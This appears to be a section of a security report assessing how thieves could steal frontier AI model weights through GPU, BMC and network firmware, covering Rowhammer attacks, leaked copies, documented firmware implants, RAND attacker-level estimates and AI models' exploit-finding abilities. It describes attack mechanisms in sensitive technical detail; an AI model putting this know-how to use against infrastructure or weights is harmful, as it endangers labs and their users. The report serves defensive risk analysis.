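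GPUBreach reaches the host even with the IOMMU on. The host's driver sets aside memory for messages from the GSP, and the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. Each message includes a count of its pieces. The driver had room for 16 but did not check the count, so the researchers forged a message with a count of 17. The extra piece overwrote the driver's data, which let them change four bytes anywhere in the operating system's kernel and give their program administrator rights. They assumed an attacker could learn the necessary memory addresses by other known techniques.

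The driver trusted the message because it was supposed to come from the GSP, so a thief who had compromised the GSP's firmware could have sent the same message without Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. They told NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA can fix such mistakes in the driver. Until it has fixed them all, the IOMMU protects the host from a compromised GPU less than its settings suggest.

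Both teams worked with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit. On these cards, it uses about 6% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out A-series workstation GPUs with ECC off by default. NVIDIA advised concerned owners to switch it on.

That advice held for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made the attack far more powerful by spending more of each cycle on the rows that cause bit flips and less on the decoys. It also found that the memory's protective refreshes come much less often than earlier researchers had assumed. On four workstation cards, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, against 758 in the comparable GDDRHammer test.

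With that many flips, some fall close together. These GPUs' ECC can repair one flip in a 16-byte block and detect two, but it can mistake three for a different error and repair the data wrongly. On an A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor found one such triple flip that gave administrator rights on the host, even with the IOMMU on. It also found 26 usable double flips. The GPU detects these and shuts the program down, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and with the IOMMU off the attack needs less than one millisecond. The preparation took about four days and the final attack under two minutes.

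The table lists where each team found bit flips. It includes GeForge, a separate 2026 attack that also corrupts page tables. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 flips for GeForge on an RTX 3060, which shows that the problem extends to gaming cards.

| Attack | Bit flips on | No bit flips on | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | A100, RTX 3080 (laptop) | Damage to a model's accuracy |
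| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards | 8 RTX 6000 Ada cards | All GPU and host memory, with ECC and IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | | Control of the host, with IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | RTX 3080 (laptop), L4 | All GPU memory, and control of the host with IOMMU on and ECC off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, A30, Ada workstation cards | Control of the host, with ECC on |

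Every vulnerable card belongs to NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation and uses GDDR6 memory. The data-centre GPUs that run frontier models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none of these teams has reported a bit flip on it. This is weak evidence that HBM is safe, because the two HBM cards in the table, the A100 and A30, are also Ampere models and use older versions of the memory than the H100 and its successors. The newer versions have error correction inside the chip, which Lin and colleagues expect to make an attack harder but not impossible. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA has said in a notice that its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may also be affected. The paper lists the attack's effect under confidential computing as unknown.

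NVIDIA has since updated its guidance. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium that passed the notice on to its members, notes that GPUThor has no entry in the public vulnerability database because Rowhammer is a general weakness of memory chips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the exploit code will be public on 15 November. After that, anyone with access to a vulnerable card will need considerably less skill to carry out the attack.

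Rowhammer currently poses little danger to frontier weights, because the thief needs to run a program on a GPU that holds the model, and the attack only works on kinds of GPU that labs don't use for their largest models. An engineer's workstation with an A6000 is a more realistic target. But a malicious program running under the engineer's own account can probably steal their credentials without administrator access, so Rowhammer would add little even there. The danger would grow if someone found a way to flip bits in newer HBM, and attestation would not reveal the attack.

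### Forgotten and badly guarded copies

Copies of a model's weights exist outside the servers that run it for users. Training saves intermediate versions, researchers copy them for experiments, and engineers make compressed versions that are cheaper to run. Cloud partners and some customers may also hold copies. A thief needs only one of these and will prefer the one with the weakest protection. If that copy is in a storage folder anyone can open, the thief only has to find and download it, which takes very little skill or money. An employee of a customer that holds a copy can do the same.

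In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The most likely source is someone with approved access, who would not have needed to attack firmware or break into Meta's systems in any other way. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had the files, and developers were soon building their own models from them.

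The leak from the French developer Mistral was similar. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was a compressed and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak but not recover the weights.

No protection on the lab's own GPUs, in firmware or elsewhere, would have prevented either leak. Compression also makes theft easier. Storing each of a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a two-terabyte model to half a terabyte, usually with only some loss of quality. A lab that relies on noticing very large transfers has to set its alarms low enough to catch these smaller copies.

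### How few public cases involve frontier weights

The best-known leaks of weights from major language-model developers are those of LLaMA and Mistral. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, and neither model was the most capable of its time. Intruders have also stolen weights at least once. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company, reported a breach of its code repositories, and its image-generation model was soon circulating on file-sharing sites.

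In the other incidents, Ding took documents, Storm-0558 took email, and the Mythos group gained use of a model but not its weights. Researchers demonstrated the container flaw and the Rowhammer attacks. No theft of a leading lab's most capable, closely held weights has been publicly confirmed, whether through firmware or any other route.

The public record is a poor guide to what the most skilled thieves do. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers posted the files publicly, and Ding's case because prosecutors took him to court. A government that had copied a frontier model for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet, and the lab might never find out. The known cases are good evidence that simple routes work, especially through contractors and customers, but much weaker evidence that a state would use only those routes against a well-defended lab.

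## Has device firmware been attacked in practice?

Attackers have used device firmware in real operations since about 2010. The documented cases involve hard drives, BMCs and firewalls. None involves the firmware of a GPU, NIC or DPU, and no AI company is known to have been a victim. The evidence for AI hardware consists of laboratory demonstrations and flaws that vendors have disclosed.

### Confirmed attacks

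The oldest case became public in February 2015, when the Russian security company Kaspersky described a spy group it called the Equation Group. One of the group's tools could rewrite the firmware of more than a dozen brands of hard drive, including Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. Most outside researchers attribute the group to the US National Security Agency (NSA), partly because a leaked NSA catalogue describes a tool that hides in hard-drive firmware in the same way.

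The attackers had to infect the computer before they could alter its drive. They infected one scientist's computer with a CD-ROM that contained conference photographs and three exploits, two of which used zero-day vulnerabilities. The altered firmware kept a hidden storage area that survived wiping and reformatting. The tool's internal date is June 2010, so it may have gone unreported for more than four and a half years, although malware authors can fake such dates.

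According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?*, Kaspersky's research director, Costin Raiu, said the attackers must have had the drive makers' private source code. That probably overstates the difficulty, since in 2013 a Dutch hobbyist, Jeroen Domburg, ran modified firmware on a Western Digital drive without the source code. Supporting a dozen brands reliably would still take far more work than modifying one drive.

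The second case involves iLO, the BMC in servers made by HPE. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware called iLOBleed inside iLO's firmware. According to The Record, Amnpardaz had investigated several such incidents since 2020, and the attackers hid in iLO to survive reinstallation of the operating system. They also used it to wipe the servers' disks. The implant was disguised as a normal part of the firmware. According to *Lights Out*, a conference talk on BMC security (Moore, 2026), when an administrator tried to update iLO, the implant faked the installation and remained in place.

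HPE (2022) said the attack relied on a flaw in iLO 4 that it had patched in 2017, and that the next generation, iLO 5, was not affected. The Hacker News (2021) reported that it is unknown how the attackers first got into the victims' networks. According to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*, a state-backed group was probably responsible, given the malware's sophistication. The account of the attacks comes from one company, which said of the targets only that they were in Iran.

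In the third case, attackers exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. It lets an attacker skip the login by forging one header in a web request. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives its severity as 10 out of 10 and dates its disclosure to 11 March 2025. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium, which found the flaw, thinks it may be the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue. CISA's notice does not identify the attackers or victims, or explain what the attackers did, so the listing confirms that someone exploited BMC firmware but not that they installed an implant or stole anything.

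The best-documented case is a campaign against Cisco's ASA 5500-X firewalls. The attackers used zero-days in the firewalls' VPN web service to get in over the internet without a login. They then altered the boot code on some devices. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how the implant worked. The altered boot code changed the operating system as it loaded, then restored its own original instructions in memory. It left a small piece of code in the firewall's main program that checked for VPN requests containing codes specific to that victim. Such a request loaded a second tool, LINE VIPER, which could record login traffic, let the attackers' devices skip the VPN's login checks, and suppress selected log messages.

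The implant survived restarts and firmware upgrades, and the firmware versions it targeted were fully patched at the time. Government agencies called in Cisco in May 2025, and the company published its findings on 25 September (Cisco, 2025). To find the bug, its engineers had to extract firmware from infected devices and give customers modified software with better detection. Cisco is confident that the attackers are the group behind ArcaneDoor, a campaign it had reported in early 2024. CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency order to US agencies, says this group could alter the firewalls' boot memory by 2024.

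| Case | Likely attacker | Access needed | Use of firmware | Time before it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group | NSA | Control of the host | Altered hard-drive firmware | Over four and a half years, if the tool's date is genuine |
| iLOBleed | Unknown, possibly a state | A flaw in iLO 4, patched in 2017; first entry unknown | Altered BMC firmware | About a year or more |
| AMI MegaRAC | Unknown | A connection to the BMC, without a login | Exploited BMC firmware | Unknown |
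| Cisco firewalls | The ArcaneDoor group | A connection to the VPN web service, without a login | Altered boot code | At least four months |

These cases are a better guide to the risk from BMCs than from GPUs. Cisco found altered boot code only on older models without Secure Boot, and Raiu recommended signature checks as a remedy for the attacks on hard drives. NVIDIA's current GPUs check signatures, so their firmware should be harder to alter. But AI servers also have BMCs, and some of these use AMI's firmware.

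In April 2026, CISA (2026) described FIRESTARTER, a backdoor for Cisco firewalls, including the newer Firepower line. Paganini (2026), in *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network*, reports that it infected a US agency's device in September 2025 and survived security patches. All Firepower models support Secure Boot, but the backdoor's survival does not show that Secure Boot failed, because a backdoor can survive a patch without changing the boot code.

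Criminals have used BMCs too. Moore lists a 2018 JungleSec ransomware attack in which the attackers got in through the BMC. An attacker with a BMC login already controls the host's console, so they may not need to change any firmware.

### Demonstrations on data-centre BMCs

In 2023, two members of NVIDIA's offensive research team presented a study of AMI BMC firmware that is common in data centres. They worked from an image taken from a device, without the source code. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine of them.

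Some of the attacks needed only a network connection to the BMC. The BMC would send a scrambled form of a user's password to anyone who supplied a valid username, a weakness in its management protocol that has been public since 2013. The researchers found valid usernames by timing the BMC's replies. The BMC compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so a slightly slower reply meant that more of the guess was right. They could then test password guesses against the scrambled form on their own computers, where the BMC could not lock them out. They also found a bug in the login code that let them run their own code on the BMC without a password.

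Other attacks required a BMC login but gave the researchers more access. One interface exposed the user database, which stored encrypted passwords alongside the keys to decrypt them. Another let the researchers read and change the memory of a program running on the BMC. The exploits were easier to write because the firmware lacked memory protections that are standard on ordinary computers, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses. The researchers then took over the host through the BMC's remote console.

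AMI has patched these flaws, and an attacker would have needed to reach the BMC first, which is difficult if the operator isolates the management network. But the study is strong evidence that a skilled team can break widely used firmware without the vendor's help.

Moore's talk, given three years later, suggests the problem extends well beyond AMI. With extensive help from language models, he examined BMCs and similar management devices and confirmed 123 flaws across 31 vendors, including 23 critical or high-severity flaws. Most required a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, gave an attacker administrator access without one.

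Moore also measured how many management devices on corporate networks an attacker could take over without credentials. Of about 130,000 devices, 8.3% were vulnerable through previously known flaws alone, and 29.2% were vulnerable when the new flaws were included. A frontier lab may protect its BMCs better than the average company, but an attacker who reaches a management network has a reasonable chance of finding a weak device.

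Using administrator access to alter firmware was harder, and using the altered firmware to reach the host was harder still. But some vendors' signature checks were weak. In one vendor's update process, Moore found only a checksum, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes. Another vendor's BMC read its signature-checking key from a file that an attacker could replace.

The work has some bearing on AI hardware, since Moore's comparison of attack chains includes NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, although he tested physical servers from only two vendors. He also describes a management bus that connects the BMC to components such as GPUs and network cards. The BMC trusts whatever is on this bus, and some of the code that reads the components' replies has memory bugs, so a thief who had compromised a network card might be able to attack the BMC from inside the server.

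### Published flaws in NVIDIA's GPU and network firmware

NVIDIA's security bulletins also report firmware bugs in its AI hardware, including two disclosed in early 2025 in its HGX boards, which hold eight Hopper GPUs. The more serious one, CVE-2024-0114, was in the board's own management controller. An attacker with administrator access to the server's BMC could use the bug to gain administrator access to that controller, which would bring them closer to the GPUs. NVIDIA listed code execution and information disclosure among the possible results.

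The other bug, CVE-2024-0141, was in the GPU's start-up firmware. An attacker needed only a cloud customer's access to the GPU to exploit it, but NVIDIA said the result would be a denial of service, which would not let the attacker read weights.

In September 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23256, a vulnerability in the management interface of its BlueField DPUs. An attacker with local access could change the card's configuration without proper authorisation, which could lead to higher privileges or information disclosure. On a server where the DPU separates the tenant from the rest of the data centre, a flaw of this kind could matter a great deal if the tenant has the necessary access.

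All three attacks require already having some access to the hardware or its management system. NVIDIA's descriptions are brief and tend to list the worst possible consequences, so they don't show that anyone could have stolen a model this way. They also cover only bugs that somebody found and NVIDIA disclosed. Outsiders have much less opportunity to look for bugs in closed GPU firmware than in BMC firmware, so a low count of known GPU firmware bugs is weak evidence that the code is safe.

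### The disputed Supermicro story

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny spying chips on Supermicro server boards, and that this affected almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple. If true, this would be the most important public example of an attack on server hardware before delivery.

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and its British counterpart said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired to test its boards found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and in 2021 published a second one, which added claims about altered start-up firmware and which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced one of the alleged chips. Such an attack is technically possible, but the story is weak evidence that one took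 place.

### What the lack of known cases means

Few known firmware attacks could mean few attacks or poor detection. If attackers have carried out *N* firmware thefts, and each has an independent chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that none is public is (1 − *d*)^*N*. For ten thefts, this is about 3% if *d* is 30%, so the absence of public cases would be good evidence against ten thefts. If *d* is 5%, it is about 60%, and the absence would be weak evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how likely a firmware attack is to be discovered and disclosed.

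The chance that a firmware implant is found and publicly reported is probably low. Most hard drives in 2015 had a function for writing firmware but none for reading it back, which left defenders "practically blind", as Raiu told Kaspersky. He added that reinstalling the firmware didn't always help, because updates left some areas of it untouched. The iLOBleed implant could fake a successful update because administrators relied on the infected controller to report its own firmware version. A company that does find an implant may also decide not to disclose it.

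Official records can also lag behind the attacks. Moore calls one iLO bug from 2017 the most exploited of all, and says attackers used it in 2017 and 2018. Yet he says CISA's catalogue included no BMC bug until it listed the AMI flaw in 2025.

Some evidence of state attacks is not public. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight theft, including six government specialists in national security. It looked for public evidence that someone had carried out each type of attack. It found none for a small number of advanced attacks by states, but included them because several experts testified that they had happened. Outsiders can't check this testimony, and it doesn't show how many of those attacks used firmware. Still, it directly supports the view that the public record is missing some of the most capable attackers' work.

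Frontier weights have been an obvious target for only a few years, and the Equation Group's tool may have gone unreported for more than four. If someone used compromised firmware to steal weights from an AI lab in 2025, the theft might not become public until 2030, if ever.

However, victims can detect an operation even if its firmware implant is well hidden. The attackers behind iLOBleed wiped disks, which their victims were bound to notice. A weight thief has no reason to wipe disks, but has to move a very large file out of the company. If firmware attacks on AI companies were common, somebody would probably have caught one by now, perhaps by investigating an unexplained transfer.

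The simplest explanation for most of the lack of public reports is that thieves rarely need to attack firmware, because stolen logins and ordinary software bugs still work. That explanation is weakest for a state attacking a lab that has closed those routes. Such attacks would be few and carefully hidden, so the public record might look much the same even if some had succeeded.

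## Which attackers would need to attack firmware?

A thief needs to attack firmware only if easier methods are likely to fail, and can do so only with enough skill, money and access. The most detailed public estimates of what different attackers can do come from RAND. In 2024 it combined its experts' opinions on 38 methods that could help a thief reach a model's weights, and scored each method for each level of attacker, from OC1 to OC5.

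### RAND's feasibility scores

Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation would succeed. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the scores for eight of the methods.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
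| Exploiting exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Obtaining secret material that defeats a security protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

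The scores rise most sharply between OC2 and OC3. A lone professional has a 20–40% chance of finding and using a zero-day, while a strong OC3 group has a 60–80% chance. Even a top-priority state operation has only about an even chance with either of the last two methods. It has a better than 80% chance with each of the other six, so it would rarely need to try the two harder methods.

This conclusion applies to RAND's assumed target, an average technology company at SL1 with only widely available security. A frontier lab should be better defended, which would lower the scores for tricking staff or finding exposed credentials. But for attacks aimed at a particular defence, the experts assumed that the target had that defence, so the low scores for breaking hardware security already account for it. The gap between the easy and hard methods is therefore probably smaller at a well-defended lab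 than in the table.

Firmware has no row of its own. A bug in GPU firmware would count as a zero-day, a stolen firmware-signing key would count as secret material, and a malicious update from the vendor would come under services and equipment. But these rows also cover much easier attacks. A zero-day in a little-known office program counts as much as one in an H100's firmware, and breaking into a small supplier counts as much as breaking into NVIDIA. So the 4s at OC3 are probably too high for firmware.

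RAND also counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the thief get to the weights, even if several steps remain, so the scores don't measure the chance of a completed theft. A thief who has to complete four steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only 41% of the time. But a low score for one operation can still mean a serious risk if many attackers try. If ten groups each have a 10% chance (a score of 1), there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming their attempts are independent.

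RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about supply chains, physical access and what states can do, the areas that matter most for firmware. RAND thinks the scores may be too low for states. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

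### How much a firmware route adds

Suppose a thief can try two easy routes, perhaps a stolen login and a bribed employee, as well as a firmware attack. Call their chances of success *a*, *b* and *f*. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

P = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

The table uses invented probabilities to show how firmware's contribution depends on the other routes. It gives firmware a 30% chance throughout.

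| Chance for each easy route | Total without firmware | Total with firmware | Added by firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 75.0% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| 20% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 19.2 points |
| 5% | 9.8% | 36.8% | about 27 points |

Firmware attacks increase the total risk of theft by their own chance of success multiplied by the chance that every other route fails. Securing the firmware perfectly would only reduce the risk from 99.3% to 99.0% at a lab with weak logins and careless staff, but it would remove almost three quarters of the risk at a lab that has cut each easy route to 5%. With these numbers, once the total risk from the other routes falls below about 23%, firmware adds more risk than all of them combined.

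A group's chance of a successful firmware attack, *f*, matters just as much. If *f* is only 2% for a criminal group, firmware adds at most two percentage points to the risk from that group, however well the lab has closed the other routes to its weights.

Firmware attacks often violate the assumption of independence, mainly because many of them start on the host. Suppose a lab has reduced a thief's chance of taking over a host to 10%, and a GPU exploit works 30% of the time from there. The chance of completing both steps is 3%. This adds to the risk only on a server with confidential computing, and even there, protecting the host has made firmware's contribution ten times smaller. Using the full 30% makes sense only for attacks that don't go through the host, such as crafted traffic sent to a NIC, a device altered before delivery, or malicious vendor firmware.

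Different routes may also share a later step, since every theft has to get the weights out of the lab. Suppose the chances in the table's last row, 5% and 30%, already include a 50% chance of getting past the lab's network monitoring, and that the monitoring stops either all three routes or none. Then the total falls from 36.8% to 33.8%, and firmware's contribution falls from about 27 points to 24. This overlap changes the answer much less than a firmware attack's dependence on the host does.

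A failed attempt to trick an employee may alert the security team and make a later firmware attack harder, so a careful thief may not try every route. They might choose the one with a reasonable chance of success and a low chance of discovery. A state that values secrecy could therefore attack firmware while easier routes are still open.

### The level of attacker for each kind of compromise

RAND assigns a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it is meant to stop, which means an operation has a better than one-in-five chance of carrying out the attack. The next table applies this threshold to firmware attacks on a lab with good ordinary security. The placements are estimates based on RAND's nearest scores and on the public cases and demonstrations.

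| Kind of compromise | Likely level | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited BMC firmware | OC3 | OC2 to OC4 |
| Exploited GPU, NIC or DPU firmware | OC4 | OC3 to OC5 |
| Altered firmware on a device with weak signature checks | OC3 | OC2 to OC4 |
| Altered firmware on a device with sound signature checks | OC5 | OC4 to OC5 |
| Malicious vendor firmware | OC5 | OC4 to OC5 |

**Exploited firmware.** BMCs are the easiest target. An OC3 group, with ten experienced people and several months, could probably exploit one, since two NVIDIA researchers were enough to break AMI's firmware. There is a good argument that an OC2 attacker could too, because a lone professional can use a published exploit on an unpatched BMC, and the MegaRAC flaw required only a forged header. But a careful lab isolates its management network, which might raise the requirement to OC4.

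GPU firmware is harder to attack because the attacker has to find a bug in closed-source code, reach it from wherever they have access, and write an exploit that works reliably on every GPU that holds part of the model. An OC4 operation, with 100 people and a year, could reasonably expect to do this.

The case for OC3 is that academic teams already do similar work. Lin and colleagues, for example, attacked NVIDIA's driver from the GPU. Anyone can also rent a data-centre GPU to practise on, so the attacker doesn't need to buy a copy of the lab's servers. But NVIDIA doesn't publish source code for the GSP's firmware, as it does for the kernel part of its driver. No public exploit is known to have taken over that firmware on a current data-centre GPU and used it to read protected data. Someone who gives this a lot of weight could put the attack at OC5, though outsiders have had few opportunities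 to look for such bugs.

A NIC or DPU is probably between a BMC and a GPU in how hard it is to compromise. Its firmware is also mostly closed, but it processes traffic from other machines, which gives an attacker more ways to send it malformed input.

**Altered firmware.** The difficulty depends on the signature check. If it is missing or weak, an attacker who already has administrator rights mainly needs to understand the firmware well enough to change it without breaking the device. Jeroen Domburg did this to a hard drive as a hobbyist, which supports placing the attack as low as OC2. But he had the drive in front of him and could risk breaking it. A remote thief has to get the altered firmware right on a server they may never see, so OC3 is more realistic for most devices. Moore had difficulty getting from an altered BMC image to the host, which is a reason to place some of these attacks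 at OC4.

If the signature check is sound, RAND's closest score is for obtaining secret material, such as a signing key. RAND gives OC4 attackers a 20–40% chance of doing this against an average company. But a chip maker could make theft considerably harder by keeping its signing key in dedicated hardware that signs files without revealing the key. Attestation adds further difficulty.

OC5 seems a better estimate than OC4 for current GPUs, though OC4 is possible for NICs and DPUs if their makers protect signing keys less carefully. The best argument for OC4 is that attackers have stolen signing secrets before. The 2022 intruders at NVIDIA took code-signing certificates, and Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft key. But NVIDIA's stolen certificates were for Windows software, and nobody has reported the theft of a key for its GPU firmware.

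**Malicious vendor firmware.** RAND gives attacks through services and equipment a score of 5 at OC4, but gives deliberate backdoors in the products that control access only a 2 at both OC4 and OC5. The first score covers suppliers of every kind, including small ones. The second kind of attack is closer to what a thief would need to do at NVIDIA or another large chip maker, but it involves a different type of product.

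SolarWinds is the strongest precedent for OC4. In 2020 the company discovered that intruders had put malicious code into its signed software updates, which about 18,000 customers had installed. The US government later identified the intruders as Russian intelligence. But they wanted access to ordinary office networks, and their code could contact them over the internet. Code hidden in GPU firmware would normally have no such connection, and it would have to pass the vendor's testing on hardware that very few people understand.

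Another argument for OC5 is that states would hesitate to use this method. If the lab or the vendor found the code, every customer would learn of it, and the attacker would lose access everywhere at once. A state would probably save the method for its highest priorities.

A government order to the vendor doesn't fit RAND's scale well, because it depends more on legal power than on money or skill. A government with authority over the vendor might obtain a signed update with far less effort than an OC5 operation, while a foreign government can't use that route however much it spends. RAND warns that its analysis understates the difficulty faced by companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

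### Which attackers have both the ability and the need

OC1 and OC2 attackers rarely have a reason to attack firmware, unless they find an unpatched BMC. If simple methods fail, they are more likely to look for a weaker target than to spend months on one lab.

An OC3 group could attack a BMC, but mostly as another way onto the host, much as it would use an ordinary software bug. It would need to attack GPU firmware only at a lab that combined strong protection of staff and credentials with confidential computing, and even there it might do better to attack the software inside the confidential virtual machine. Most insiders don't need to attack firmware either. The exceptions are technicians who handle the servers but can't read the weights.

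OC4 is the lowest level at which attackers are likely to both need firmware attacks and be able to carry them out. A lab near SL3 can likely stop criminals and most insiders, but a state group using zero-days and supply-chain attacks still has a better chance than they do. It would probably first try versions of these attacks that don't target firmware. If those fail and the lab uses confidential computing, GPU firmware becomes a realistic target.

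OC5 attackers have the widest choice of methods, so they would hardly ever need to attack firmware to breach an average company. But they would have only difficult options against a lab that can stop most OC4 operations, and using a firmware exploit built for earlier operations may be among the easiest.

### Results from AI models that can read source code

All these placements assume that human specialists do most of the work. In 2026 AI models became much better at finding and exploiting bugs, which could bring firmware attacks within reach of smaller groups. But most of the published results come from software whose source code the model could read. An outsider attacking GPU firmware usually has only the binary, the machine code that the device runs, and has to reverse engineer it to work out what the program does.

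*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its restricted model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it run the program to test its ideas. In an experiment with Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious bugs overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

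The model found bugs in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's other defences kept it from exploiting any of them in several thousand scans. It did write exploits that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine administrator rights. It also found a flaw that let a program in a virtual machine write to the host's memory, but could not turn that flaw into a working attack.

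On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

The tests behind the rating included attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that human experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It took 29 hours to write a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It found and exploited a bug in the operating system within 12 hours. It had the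 source code in both cases, so the results don't show that it could do the same to a GPU's firmware.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found large gains in models from more than one developer. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and Mythos Preview had already performed better than previous models. The institute also uses 95 shorter tasks, which include web hacking and cryptography as well as reverse engineering, so an overall score can't show how well a model would attack firmware.

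### Results on closed binaries and firmware

There is less evidence for closed software, but it suggests that a lack of source code is less of an obstacle than it was. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from a binary, then gave it both the reconstruction and the original binary and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. They report that it found flaws in closed browsers and operating systems, and firmware flaws that let them take full control of smartphones.

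The smartphone result is the closest to an attack on an AI server's devices. It shows that a model can help find serious bugs in at least some closed firmware. Anthropic gave no details because the vendors had not yet fixed the bugs, so outsiders can't tell which part of the firmware the model attacked, how much help it had, or how hard the phones were to break into.

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering more systematically. It contains 262 binaries built from 19 programs, which cover network protocols, file formats, malware and firmware. The programs were private, so a model couldn't have seen their source code in training. A model gets credit for a binary only if it meets all six objectives. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

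This is strong evidence that Astra can understand unfamiliar compiled programs. It is weaker evidence that Astra could attack a GPU, because understanding a program is only part of finding and exploiting a bug. The overall score also combines firmware with the other programs.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware, without planting any bugs for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the hardest challenges, of which OpenAI says there were seven, and had no success against fully hardened targets. It did reverse engineer an up-to-date mobile device and discover that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. That is a flaw in closed software, but it is much less serious than control of a device's firmware.

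Irregular's results look less impressive than OpenAI's success against a hardened browser and operating system, but the targets were different, and OpenAI gave the model source code and many hours to work. Irregular's tests are probably the better guide for firmware because they were closer to what an outside attacker would face, though they don't measure success against GPU, NIC or DPU firmware.

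| Test | Source code available? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Firefox's JavaScript engine | Yes | 181 working exploits, against 2 for Opus 4.6 |
| Astra, hardened browser and operating system | Yes | Working exploits for both |
| Mythos Preview, closed software | No | Flaws in browsers, operating systems and phone firmware, with no details published |
| Astra, SRE-Bench | No | 99.2% of binaries solved, but the test does not require an exploit |
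| Astra, Irregular's real-world challenges | For some targets | 86 of 226 solved, none of them fully hardened |

### Why firmware may remain harder for AI

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, major browsers and the Linux kernel. It lists medical device firmware as software that doesn't, and GPU firmware probably doesn't either. Astra's score on private binaries is some evidence that models can handle unfamiliar software, but GPU firmware also interacts with hardware that its maker barely documents. A model may read the code correctly and still not know what happens when the code writes to an unexplained register.

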